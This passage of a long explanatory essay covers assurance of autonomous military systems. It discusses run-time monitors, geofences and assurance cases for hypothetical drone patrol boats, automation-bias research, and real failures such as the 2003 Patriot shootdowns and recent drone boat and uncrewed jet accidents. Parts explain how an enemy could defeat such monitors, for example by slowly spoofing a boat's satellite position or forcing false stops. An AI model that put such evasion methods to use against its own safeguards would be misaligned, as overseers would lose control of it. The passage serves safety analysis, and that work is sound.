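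Fasano and Silva's examples of prohibited behaviour include entering a restricted area, interfering with sensitive infrastructure, continuing to operate with degraded sensors, and attacking forbidden types of target. A sidecar could use a position sensor to enforce the rule against entering restricted areas. To enforce the rule on targets, something would still have to recognise them, even if a separate program applied the rule. Fasano and Silva acknowledge that it is hard to verify that something never happens. They recommend varied scenarios, stress tests and deliberately inserted faults, but these have the same limits as any other testing. They apply their framework to an imaginary programme and don't claim to have validated it.

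Rules that must hold "under any conditions" can also be impossible to satisfy together. A boat might have orders never to leave its area and never to come within 50 metres of a ferry. If a ferry approaches it at the edge of the area, the boat may have to break one of these orders. Somebody has to rank the prohibitions in advance, as the F-16 designers did with their requirements.

#### Replacing recognition with geometry

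A navy can sometimes replace a limit that depends on recognizing ferries with one that doesn't. If 95 of every 100 ferries keep to a marked lane, the monitor could lock the gun whenever the line of fire crosses that lane. It would need only the boat's position, the gun's bearing and a chart. The recognition software would make as many mistakes as before, but they could endanger only the 5 ferries in 100 that leave the lane. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar change for an autonomous shuttle bus, which would need no sophisticated perception if it had its own isolated track. But an enemy who discovers the navy's rule will attack from the ferry lane, because the gun can't fire into it.

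Geometric limits are less help with general-purpose AI, such as an agent that proposes plans to a commander. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can work out the hazards of a system with a specific job, but not those of a system that might do almost anything. They add that engineers can guard the second kind of system only weakly, and only for very general properties such as obeying the law. A separate program could still check parts of a plan, such as whether every unit has enough fuel and stays in its own sector.

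### Fallbacks and false stops in combat

Run-time assurance needs a fallback action that leaves the vehicle in a safe state. In peacetime a boat can usually slow down, hold position and call for help, but in a battle holding position makes it an easy target. Similarly, an aircraft that climbs to avoid a hill may become visible to enemy radar. The mathematics of safe sets still works if engineers include the enemy's possible actions, but the set of safe states may then be very small or empty.

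Engineers therefore have to decide whom the fallback protects. If the boat's gun defaults to holding fire, the ferries are safe from it, but the boat may be lost. A navy can reasonably accept that risk for an uncrewed boat on patrol. The choice is harder if the boat is defending a crewed warship against missiles, because people may die if the gun holds fire.

False stops also add up quickly. A monitor that checks a boat once a second makes 86,400 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm, the monitor would interrupt each boat about nine times a day, and a fleet of 500 boats more than 4,000 times. Designers can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor will then miss more real dangers. Hobbs and colleagues compare the F-16 system with lift doors, which can tolerate many false alarms because people can almost always take the stairs.

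An enemy can cause false stops on purpose. If the boat always halts when something crosses its bow at 100 metres, a few people in dinghies can keep it from moving. The designers could have the boat turn away instead of stopping, or vary its response, but a less predictable fallback is harder to assure.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a vehicle several backup guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, with a detector to choose among them. For the boat, one guard might suit open water and another a crowded harbour approach. This should reduce false stops if the detector chooses correctly, but an opponent would have a reason to make it choose wrongly. They also recommend recording breaches of less critical limits as early warnings. If the boats pass within 250 metres of other vessels much more often after an update, the navy can investigate before one passes within 200 metres.

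An off switch helped pilots trust the F-16 system. On an uncrewed boat, a distant commander would control the switch and would be most tempted to use it under attack, which is probably also when the software is least reliable.

### Jammed and falsified positions

Even a geofence depends on a measurement that an enemy can attack. ASTM allows the monitor and the recovery function to use only data that have passed the input manager's checks. Plain jamming is fairly easy to detect because the satellite signal disappears. The F-16 system does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because bad navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot then flies without its protection, but an uncrewed boat has no pilot aboard to take over.

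False signals are more dangerous than missing ones. The input manager would probably reject a position that jumped by a kilometre in a second, but an enemy could shift the apparent position by half a metre a second, or 1.8 kilometres in an hour. The boat can estimate its own movement from its compass and its speed through the water, but a one-knot current would carry it at about the same rate, so the discrepancy would look natural. Both the learned controller and the monitor would then treat the boat as inside its area when it was not. A limit that appeared to be independent would therefore have the shared cause of failure from the earlier calculation.

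A radar fix on a charted headland would expose the deception, because it doesn't use satellites. Without one, the monitor can shrink the permitted area as the boat's position becomes less certain. If the uncertainty grows by 1.8 kilometres an hour, the monitor has to move each edge of the area inwards at the same rate. An area 10 kilometres wide would shrink to nothing in less than three hours. The navy has to decide before the patrol what the boat should do then, and it can't simply order the boat home, because the boat would have no exact position to navigate from.

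## Whether the whole system can compensate for uncertain parts

A boat with a false satellite position may still be safe if a sailor watching its video notices that the coastline doesn't match that position and stops the boat. Engineers who reason about the whole system count that sailor as part of it, along with the procedures, the other equipment and the choice of mission. They can then tolerate a component that makes mistakes, provided other parts of the system catch enough of them. This suits learned components, which nobody can make perfect. But a navy that relies on sailors to catch the mistakes has to find out how often they catch them.

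In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's chief AI office, want every programme to show that its system as a whole will do its job "without introducing unacceptable risks", within a defined scope and throughout its life. The programme breaks this claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Safety, security, legal and performance evidence all go into one argument, because separate reviews can each approve a system that is dangerous as a whole. For example, security testers might check a robot's network and safety engineers its motors, while neither group checks whether a doctored image could make it swerve.

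### A short assurance case for the patrol boats

Suppose ten boats each patrol a marked area for six hours a day, in daylight, for 90 days, and sailors ashore must authorise every shot. If each boat meets 100 vessels a day, the fleet meets 90,000. The risk owner will approve the patrols if the chance of firing on a civilian vessel during the 90 days is below 10 percent. (A full case would also have to show that the boats find attack craft, since a fleet that never fired would meet this limit easily.)

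| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The software wrongly labels no more than one civilian vessel in 1,000 "hostile" | A sea trial of 2,995 encounters without an error | The trial had no haze and few winter fishing boats |
| Sailors reject at least 99 of every 100 wrong "hostile" labels | Simulator exercises | Sailors in an exercise expect mistakes, but on a quiet patrol they may not |
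| A warning by radio and loudspeaker resolves nine in ten of the remaining mistakes | Records from crewed patrols | Some fishermen have no radio or don't understand the warning |
| The gun cannot fire without authorisation or outside the marked area | Proofs and tests of the gun's lock | An enemy falsifies the boat's position |
| The commander recalls the boats in bad weather | Written orders and drills | A commander short of crewed boats leaves them out |

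If the lock and the recall work, the expected number of shots at civilian vessels is

90,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.09

The software would wrongly label 90 civilian vessels "hostile", and the fleet would fire on all 90 if the software alone decided. With sailors checking, about one of those labels would be accepted, and the warning would usually prevent the shot. The expected number of shots at civilian vessels is 0.09, which means roughly a 9 percent chance of at least one, so the patrols narrowly qualify.

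As with a controller and its monitor, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. Sailors see the same blurred video as the software, so the blur could cause both to make mistakes at the same time.

Real assurance cases are much longer, and engineers divide them into modules. *ACCESS* (2024) includes part of an assurance case for an autonomous underwater vehicle. The case's argument about avoiding fixed obstacles applies only while the operator is not in control, and a separate operator module covers the times when the operator is. This layout makes a missing module fairly obvious.

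The weakest sub-claim in the boats' assurance case is the one about sailors. An exercise provides little evidence of how a sailor will respond to a wrong label after three weeks of correct ones. Engineers call this an assurance deficit, a known gap in the evidence or knowledge that supports such a case. If sailors accept one wrong label in 10 instead of one in 100, the expected number of shots rises to 0.9, and the chance of at least one rises to 59 percent.

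### How often people accept a machine's mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, such as a false "hostile" label, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman et al., 2024) reports two experiments with alarming results. In a simulated drone mission, each participant saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot that had said it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed with the participant at random.

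When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answers 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. The 423 people online reversed theirs 67 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

These results don't show that sailors would do the same. The participants were not military, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real targeting. Participants also couldn't look at the evidence again, and nobody told them afterwards who had been right. They remembered the evidence only faintly, so it was fairly reasonable to defer to a robot that seemed competent. A sailor, by contrast, can zoom in on the video, and the navy can tell the sailor how often the software errs.

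The best military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026). The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person identified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer.

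In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in testing, which suggests they paid attention to evidence of quality.

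West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the experiment can't show that this teaching caused the difference between their results and the public's. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, and the public took the test three years before the cadets. Horowitz says in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

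Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That would be a serious problem, but the figure is hard to interpret because only switching to the advice counted as following it. Cadets who were right from the start and kept their answers may have counted as rejecting it.

Even the low end of the estimate for cadets, 4.4 percent, is more than four times the rate that the boats' case allows for sailors. At 8.3 percent, the fleet would have about an even chance of firing on a civilian vessel within 90 days. Sailors with more time might do better than the cadets, but they might also do worse because they may see the machine's label before making their own judgment. People in both experiments gave their own answer before they heard the machine's.

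Other research gives some reason for optimism. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks suited to their work, and the bias was much weaker wherever experts did realistic tasks. People may also be more sceptical of some kinds of advice. One participant in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

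Small details of the interface matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If a sailor can accept a label with one key but must write a reason to reject it, the navy should expect more wrong labels to get through.

An organisation's habits can lead its operators to rely more on the machine or more on their own judgement. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the US Army's practice with the Patriot missile system favoured the machine, while the US Navy's practice with Aegis favoured the human. Favouring the human isn't always safer. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that Aegis had correctly identified as civilian.

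### Eighteen seconds for each label

On a busy day, each of the ten boats might meet 120 vessels in six hours. One sailor confirming every label would then have 200 to check an hour, with 18 seconds for each.

If a proper check takes a minute, the sailor can make 60 an hour and has to accept the other 140 unchecked. If the sailor picks which vessels to check at random, even one who never made a mistake would catch only 30 percent of the software's errors.

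A sensible sailor would instead spend the time on the few vessels labelled "hostile" and glance at the rest. That protects the ferries, but an attack craft labelled "fishing boat" would usually slip past, because the sailor uses the software's labels to choose which vessels to check closely. This approach also fails in a raid, when dozens of vessels are labelled "hostile" at once. It doesn't help a headquarters that receives 200 proposed targets an hour either, because none of them is labelled harmless.

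Better software does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) of the Army War College relays a stronger claim, that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

Whether that is true depends on how fast attention declines. Suppose the software improves from one false "hostile" label in 1,000 vessels to one in 10,000. If sailors used to miss one false label in 100 and now miss one in five, uncaught false labels double from one in 100,000 vessels to one in 50,000, and the better software has made the whole system worse. If sailors now miss only one in 20, the rate falls to one in 200,000, half what it was before the upgrade. A navy that upgrades its software therefore needs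 to test its sailors again.

### What to do about the missing number

The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* gives four general ways to deal with a gap in assurance: change the design, restrict use, gather more information, or accept the risk.

The navy could hide the software's label until the sailor has chosen one. Holbrook and colleagues suggest testing this kind of forced deliberation. But their participants also answered first and still deferred to the machine, so it would be safer to keep the gun locked after any disagreement until another sailor, who has seen neither answer, has looked at the video. The navy might lose a boat during the delay if the vessel really is an attack craft.

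Restricting use is simpler. If each sailor supervised no more than three boats, they would receive 60 labels an hour on a busy day and could spend one minute checking each. Ten boats would then need four sailors on watch instead of one, which would remove some of the savings that made uncrewed boats attractive.

The navy could learn more by planting false "hostile" labels during ordinary patrols, with the gun locked for those vessels. As with the boat's monitor, sailors would have to catch 299 in a row to support the claim that they miss no more than one in 100. At ten a day, that would take a month. Planted labels also keep sailors alert, so the result would hold only while the planting continued. The result would also be an average across the crew. With ten sailors, each would see about 30 planted labels, too few to identify a careless sailor.

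A risk owner who is considering accepting the risk instead should look at the pessimistic figure. The predicted chance of firing on a civilian vessel is 9 percent, but the true chance may be 59 percent. Someone who would refuse to accept a 59 percent chance has no good reason to sign off while the gap between the two figures remains.

It is probably best to start with three boats per sailor and plant false labels from the first day. The University of York points out that operators can relax restrictions as they learn more, without exposing anyone to an intolerable risk in the meantime.

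### Permissions that widen and shrink

Engineers call this through-life assurance. In the framework by Kapusta and colleagues, a programme prepares for assurance by writing down its claims, establishes it through repeated assessment and improvement, and maintains it while the system is in service. Maintaining assurance includes monitoring the system and gathering feedback from operators. It also includes reassessing the system at regular intervals, after any major change, and whenever someone finds an unexpected risk.

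Kapusta and colleagues expect clear, consistent requirements to speed up fielding, partly because offices could reuse one another's evidence instead of repeating tests. But they set no level of acceptable risk, so two programmes could follow the framework and tolerate very different numbers of mistakes. They also assign no roles, and they acknowledge that the steps need more detail before programmes can apply them.

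A proposal from the Royal Navy and Cranfield University is more specific about how an autonomous system would get permission to operate. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, explain that the navy now certifies equipment as "safe to operate" and trains people to "operate safely", much as a British driver needs both a roadworthy car and a licence. Neither process suits an autonomous system, because equipment authorities can't assess its judgement with their usual methods and training authorities are set up to teach humans. They propose a third status, "safe to operate itself safely". A system would first get interim accreditation for one environment, then earn full accreditation through consistently safe service. The navy could withdraw accreditation at any time.

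For the patrol boats, the rules might look like this:

| Event | Sub-claims that lose support | Permission afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sailors catch 299 planted labels in a row | None | Each sailor may supervise four boats, on trial |
| Developers retrain the recognition software | Software and sailors | Three boats per sailor, with the gun locked until both pass new tests |
| A new crew takes over | Sailors | Three boats per sailor until the crew passes the planted-label test |
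| The enemy starts using captured fishing boats | Software, sailors and warnings | Surveillance only |

Retraining the software undermines the evidence about the sailors who use it as well as the evidence about the software itself, because the sailors have learned to expect the old version's errors. A sailor who knows that the old version confuses tall masts with missile launchers will be looking for the wrong mistake if the new version makes different ones. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes methods for finding which parts of an assurance case an update affects, so that engineers can renew the evidence for those parts and keep the rest.

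A change can leave a safety claim unsupported even if the boat is as safe as before. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a shift in conditions that invalidates the data used to set a monitor's threshold.

Some engineers want software to update the confidence in each safety claim during operation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) presents a method that raises confidence while no violations occur and lowers it promptly when one does, and demonstrates it in simulation on a car's traffic-cone detector. The quick drop makes sense, since one failure can reveal more than a thousand successes. The slow rise is riskier, because a navy that never learns whom its boat fired on would record no violation, and confidence would keep rising even if the target was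 wrong.

Spayne and colleagues expect that some autonomous systems will never qualify, and they consider it unviable for now to make buying such systems the norm. They based their model on a literature review and 20 interviews, and were still checking it with officers and engineers when they published it.

### Judging the fit of people and machines

Pfaff would change what the military measures. He accepts reliability as a good standard for a classifier, because people can check its answers and retrain it, but thinks the standard works badly for AI that proposes plans or predicts what an enemy will do. A plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed by coincidence. He borrows terms from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, calling the identification of an enemy vehicle a "puzzle", which has a right answer, and the enemy's intent a "mystery", which does not.

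For mysteries, Pfaff would ask how well the whole system of people, machines and procedures fits its surroundings. This includes whether it picks up and presents the relevant information, produces plausible explanations that people can act on, and revises them when events contradict them. Commanders would ask these questions again in every decision cycle. Pfaff compares this kind of trust to trust in one's senses, and notes that a predator survives without catching everything it chases.

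He is right that a headquarters can make bad decisions with an accurate model. But he doesn't say how to measure fit or how poor the fit must be before a commander should stop using a system, so two officers could watch the same staff and disagree about the fit. He also treats too much as uncheckable. For instance, a staff that keeps records can find out whether an AI's predictions of enemy movements are calibrated. The predator comparison is a poor guide to weapons because a predator that misses only goes hungry, while a boat that picks the wrong target kills the people aboard that target.

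Others suspect that focusing on human-machine teams holds developers to too low a standard. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post for Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, accepts human oversight as a necessary but temporary safeguard. Oversight works in slow, low-risk tasks, but people can't respond fast enough to more independent systems or spot every unusual failure, so the system itself has to be robust. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues instead that the main risks come from how people use and over-rely on machines.

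In the assurance case for the patrol boats, halving the software's error rate has the same effect on the final number as halving the sailors' error rate. But improved software is easier to test, and the improvement doesn't wear off at the end of a long watch, so a navy shouldn't accept weak software on the grounds that a sailor is watching. Where better software is impossible, as when minelayers look like fishermen, better supervision may be the only option left.

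### Cases that defend a decision already made

An assurance case is an argument, and people can write one to support a conclusion they have already reached. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire aboard a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety, which concluded that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

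Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recounts how the Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base helped to write it, and few there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 percent of the risks, including the one that proved fatal, had not been properly dealt with. He concluded that such cases had become "self-fulfilling" because their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He also warned of the "apologetic" case, a term from the safety researcher Tim Kelly, in which developers justify a known fault so that they don't have to redesign anything.

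The patrol boats could easily get a case like that. If an admiral has promised the boats by October, the people writing the case know what answer the admiral wants. The top-level claim in the Pentagon framework may add to the problem, since programmes are asked to argue that a system will work without unacceptable risk.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, writing them inside the armed forces and giving front-line operators a major role. For the boats, the writers would start by asking, "How could we come to fire on a ferry?" A sailor would probably soon mention the long, dull watches. Burton and colleagues' proposal that engineers keep examining their own case has the same purpose. A determined official could still ignore the answer, but if the document is short and its doubts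 are easy to find, it is harder to claim afterwards that nobody knew about them.

### Safeguards that interact

Each new safeguard is also a new part that can fail or confuse people. Five parts can interact in 10 pairs and eight parts in 28, so a navy that adds three safeguards to a five-part system nearly triples the number of pairs it has to understand.

The planted labels are an example. If the lock protecting those vessels fails, a sailor's mistake in a test becomes a real shot. A sailor who has seen hundreds of false alarms may also take a real attack for another test. Something similar happened in 1979, when training data in American missile-warning computers contributed to a false report of a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate.

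According to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, such accidents are unavoidable in some systems. Ding (2024) explains the reasoning in *Machine Failing*. In a tightly coupled system, a small fault spreads quickly, so somebody at the centre has to be in control. In a complex system, faults combine in unexpected ways, so the people on the spot need the freedom to respond. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs central and local control at once, and no organisation can fully provide both.

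Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" reply that some organisations run very complicated equipment safely. The US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, for example, have excellent safety records. Their crews defer to whoever knows most, learn from small failures and shift authority between the centre and the front line as needed. But these practices rely on experienced operators, and a new force of autonomous boats will have few people who have seen the software fail.

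Engineers can also choose safeguards that simplify the system or slow it down. The warning before firing adds a part, but it gives people time to notice a mistake, which loosens the coupling. Limiting each sailor to three boats adds no equipment. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, writing about nuclear systems for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), wants the Pentagon to remove unnecessary complexity but doubts it is willing to. She adds that major accidents come at least as much from poor management as from technical flaws.

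For the interactions that remain, *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests looking for failures during design. Engineers list every point at which a person and a machine exchange information, ask how each exchange could fail, and trace the effects through the rest of the system. For example, if a boat's label flickers between "hostile" and "fishing boat", the sailor may start to ignore it or may accept it without understanding it. The method won't reveal every combination, and its only worked example is an imaginary air traffic control system, but finding a problem during design is far less expensive than finding it at sea.

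Ding thinks both theories start too late because they concentrate on what happens after a force fields its software. He blames many military accidents on a development process in which contractors write the software and operators first try it near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. According to one study he cites on military aviation accidents, 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions are made at the concept stage. On his account, the navy should have sailors try a rough version of the boat's screen before anyone decides how many boats each sailor will supervise.

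## What trials, accidents and combat use have shown

*Machine Failing* uses as one of its main cases the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its software followed written rules, so the case can't show how well a learned component recognises targets. But few automated weapons have received as much official scrutiny, and most of the causes investigators found would be just as dangerous in a weapon with a neural network.

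### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile.

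In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, so an aircraft making an ordinary descent could meet the criteria. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery's communications equipment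 was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The identification equipment passed a check by ground crew before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it responded to any request during the mission. A senior RAF commander later recommended a second check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

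US Central Command put more weight on the Tornado's equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

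#### A safeguard that became a trigger

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, describes their solution in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). They left the batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless somebody stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire.

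On 2 April, Patriot radars reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* reports that nearby radars tracking the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake, and that each one's report made the others "increasingly confident". If interference between the radars caused the track, the second report added little independent evidence.

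In Hawley's account, the officer in charge then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Central Command's summary instead describes the order as an instruction to launch two missiles, and does not explain why the operators mistook the aircraft for a much faster missile. In Hawley's version, the standby rule had changed the effect of an ordinary command, and nobody had prepared the officer for that.

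#### Warnings the Army already had

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and its members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The Army had also known about the risks of automatic mode. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley worked on studies that found this mode unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled ambiguous cases poorly. The first guidance to crews was not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed automatic mode to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles, and no friendly aircraft was lost. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls, the Army came out of the war confident and kept using the mode. Hawley argued for caution in 1992 and "got nowhere".

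Demanding more testing might not have saved the three airmen, since tests and exercises had already revealed two of the main weaknesses. The case better supports having a risk owner who must either fix a known fault or restrict the system until somebody does. The Army had once restricted Patriot in this way, but it relaxed the limit because a short war had passed without a shootdown.

#### Three failure rates from the same two errors

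| The two shootdowns as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| Patriot's 11 engagements | 18 percent |
| Friendly sorties | 1 in 20,500 |
| Radar observations of friendly aircraft, if there were 4 million | 1 in 2 million |

Hawley uses the first of these rates. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent, or three of 12, because it also counts an incident in which an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him. The Defense Science Board says only that possible observations were "in the millions".

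A pilot deciding whether to fly near a battery needs to know how often it fires on friendly sorties, but a commander judging whether a launch is likely to be justified needs the share of engagements that involve friendly aircraft. Even if Patriot had fired on only one friendly sortie in 4,500, it would have engaged about as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

No peacetime trial could have established the rate per sortie. By the formula for clean trials, the Army would have needed about 61,400 friendly flights without a mistake to rule out a rate of one in 20,500. That is about one and a half times the number flown in the whole campaign. But exercises could still reveal that the identification system was faulty, even if they couldn't measure how often it would kill someone.

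People also mistakenly fire on their own side without an automatic mode. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the US Air Force lost an F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026, and that early indications are that another American fighter shot it down. We can't tell from one such loss whether pilots or Patriots are more dangerous to their own side, because nobody has published how many chances the pilots had to make this mistake.

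### Drone boats off California

In May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running software from the American arms company Anduril rejected their commands and idled during a US Navy exercise with 30 boats, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Crews were towing boats to shore until nine the next morning, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that also relies on The Wall Street Journal. Four sailors wrote a warning in the follow-up report, although the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

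Idling is a reasonable fallback for one boat in open water, but a dozen boats idling together become obstacles for everyone else. A test of a single boat would have shown the fallback working and would not have revealed this problem.

On 23 June, a boat made by BlackSea suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

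In July, one drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and reported that the boats came from BlackSea and its rival Saronic. An anonymous source blamed the June and July accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment, so the public doesn't know what anyone had tested beforehand. In April, the Navy office that buys such boats had called a demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels "a major step forward".

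The Pentagon then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, and put the Navy office under review. The boats remained in use, however, and in June 2026 one of Saronic's recovered two American aviators whose helicopter had gone down near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Small Wars Journal's *Meet the Drone Boat That Just Made Military History* (2026).

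People who favor learning by using equipment early can fairly call this a success. The failures happened in trials, nobody died, and within a year a boat from the same maker was saving lives. But everyone could see these failures, whereas a wrong label often goes unnoticed, and the rescue didn't require the boat to tell an enemy from a civilian.

### Fighters flown by software

In September 2023, machine-learning software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, which ran the programme, said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control but never needed to during the dogfights. The agency did not disclose who won.

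The programme had made 21 test flights since December 2022, during which its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That is an impressive pace for a crewed aircraft, and it was possible because the safety pilots were a safeguard that didn't depend on the new software. The flights are weaker evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 had passed without an intervention, they would only have ruled out an intervention rate above 13 percent of flights, and no single version of the software flew them all. The dogfights also tested how well the software could fly and fight, but not whether it could identify an enemy, since there was one opponent and everyone knew which aircraft it was.

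#### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from the California desert airport of its maker, General Atomics. The aircraft is one of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fight alongside crewed ones, so it had no safety pilot. A company spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused*. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

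General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and then conducted a joint review with the Air Force. Flights resumed on 21 May, 45 days after the crash.

General Atomics' president, David Alexander, told Steve Trimble of Aviation Week that the company's standard autopilot had flown almost 700,000 sorties, but on slow aircraft that don't make violent manoeuvres (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The new autopilot, designed for a fighter, had made about 43 flights. "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick," he said.

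Forty-three flights without a crash would have ruled out only crash rates above about 7 percent, so the loss should not have been a surprise. The old autopilot's long record was weak evidence that the new one was safe, because the new one did a different job. The new autopilot also contained the limits that stop the aircraft from overstressing itself, so a wrong figure for weight could have affected both the controller and those limits. A safeguard is much less useful when the same error can affect both it and the system it protects.

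Nothing in the published findings suggests that a learned component was at fault. The crash is a reminder that an autonomous aircraft also depends on ordinary software, which can be new and poorly tested too. It is hard to criticise learning this by losing a prototype over a desert with no one aboard. The company has not released enough information to tell whether a cheaper test on the ground would have caught the error.

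#### From formation flying to a live missile

The Air Force's tests moved quickly in the autumn:

- In early October, the pilot of an F-22 fighter took control of another design, the YFQ-44A, in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).
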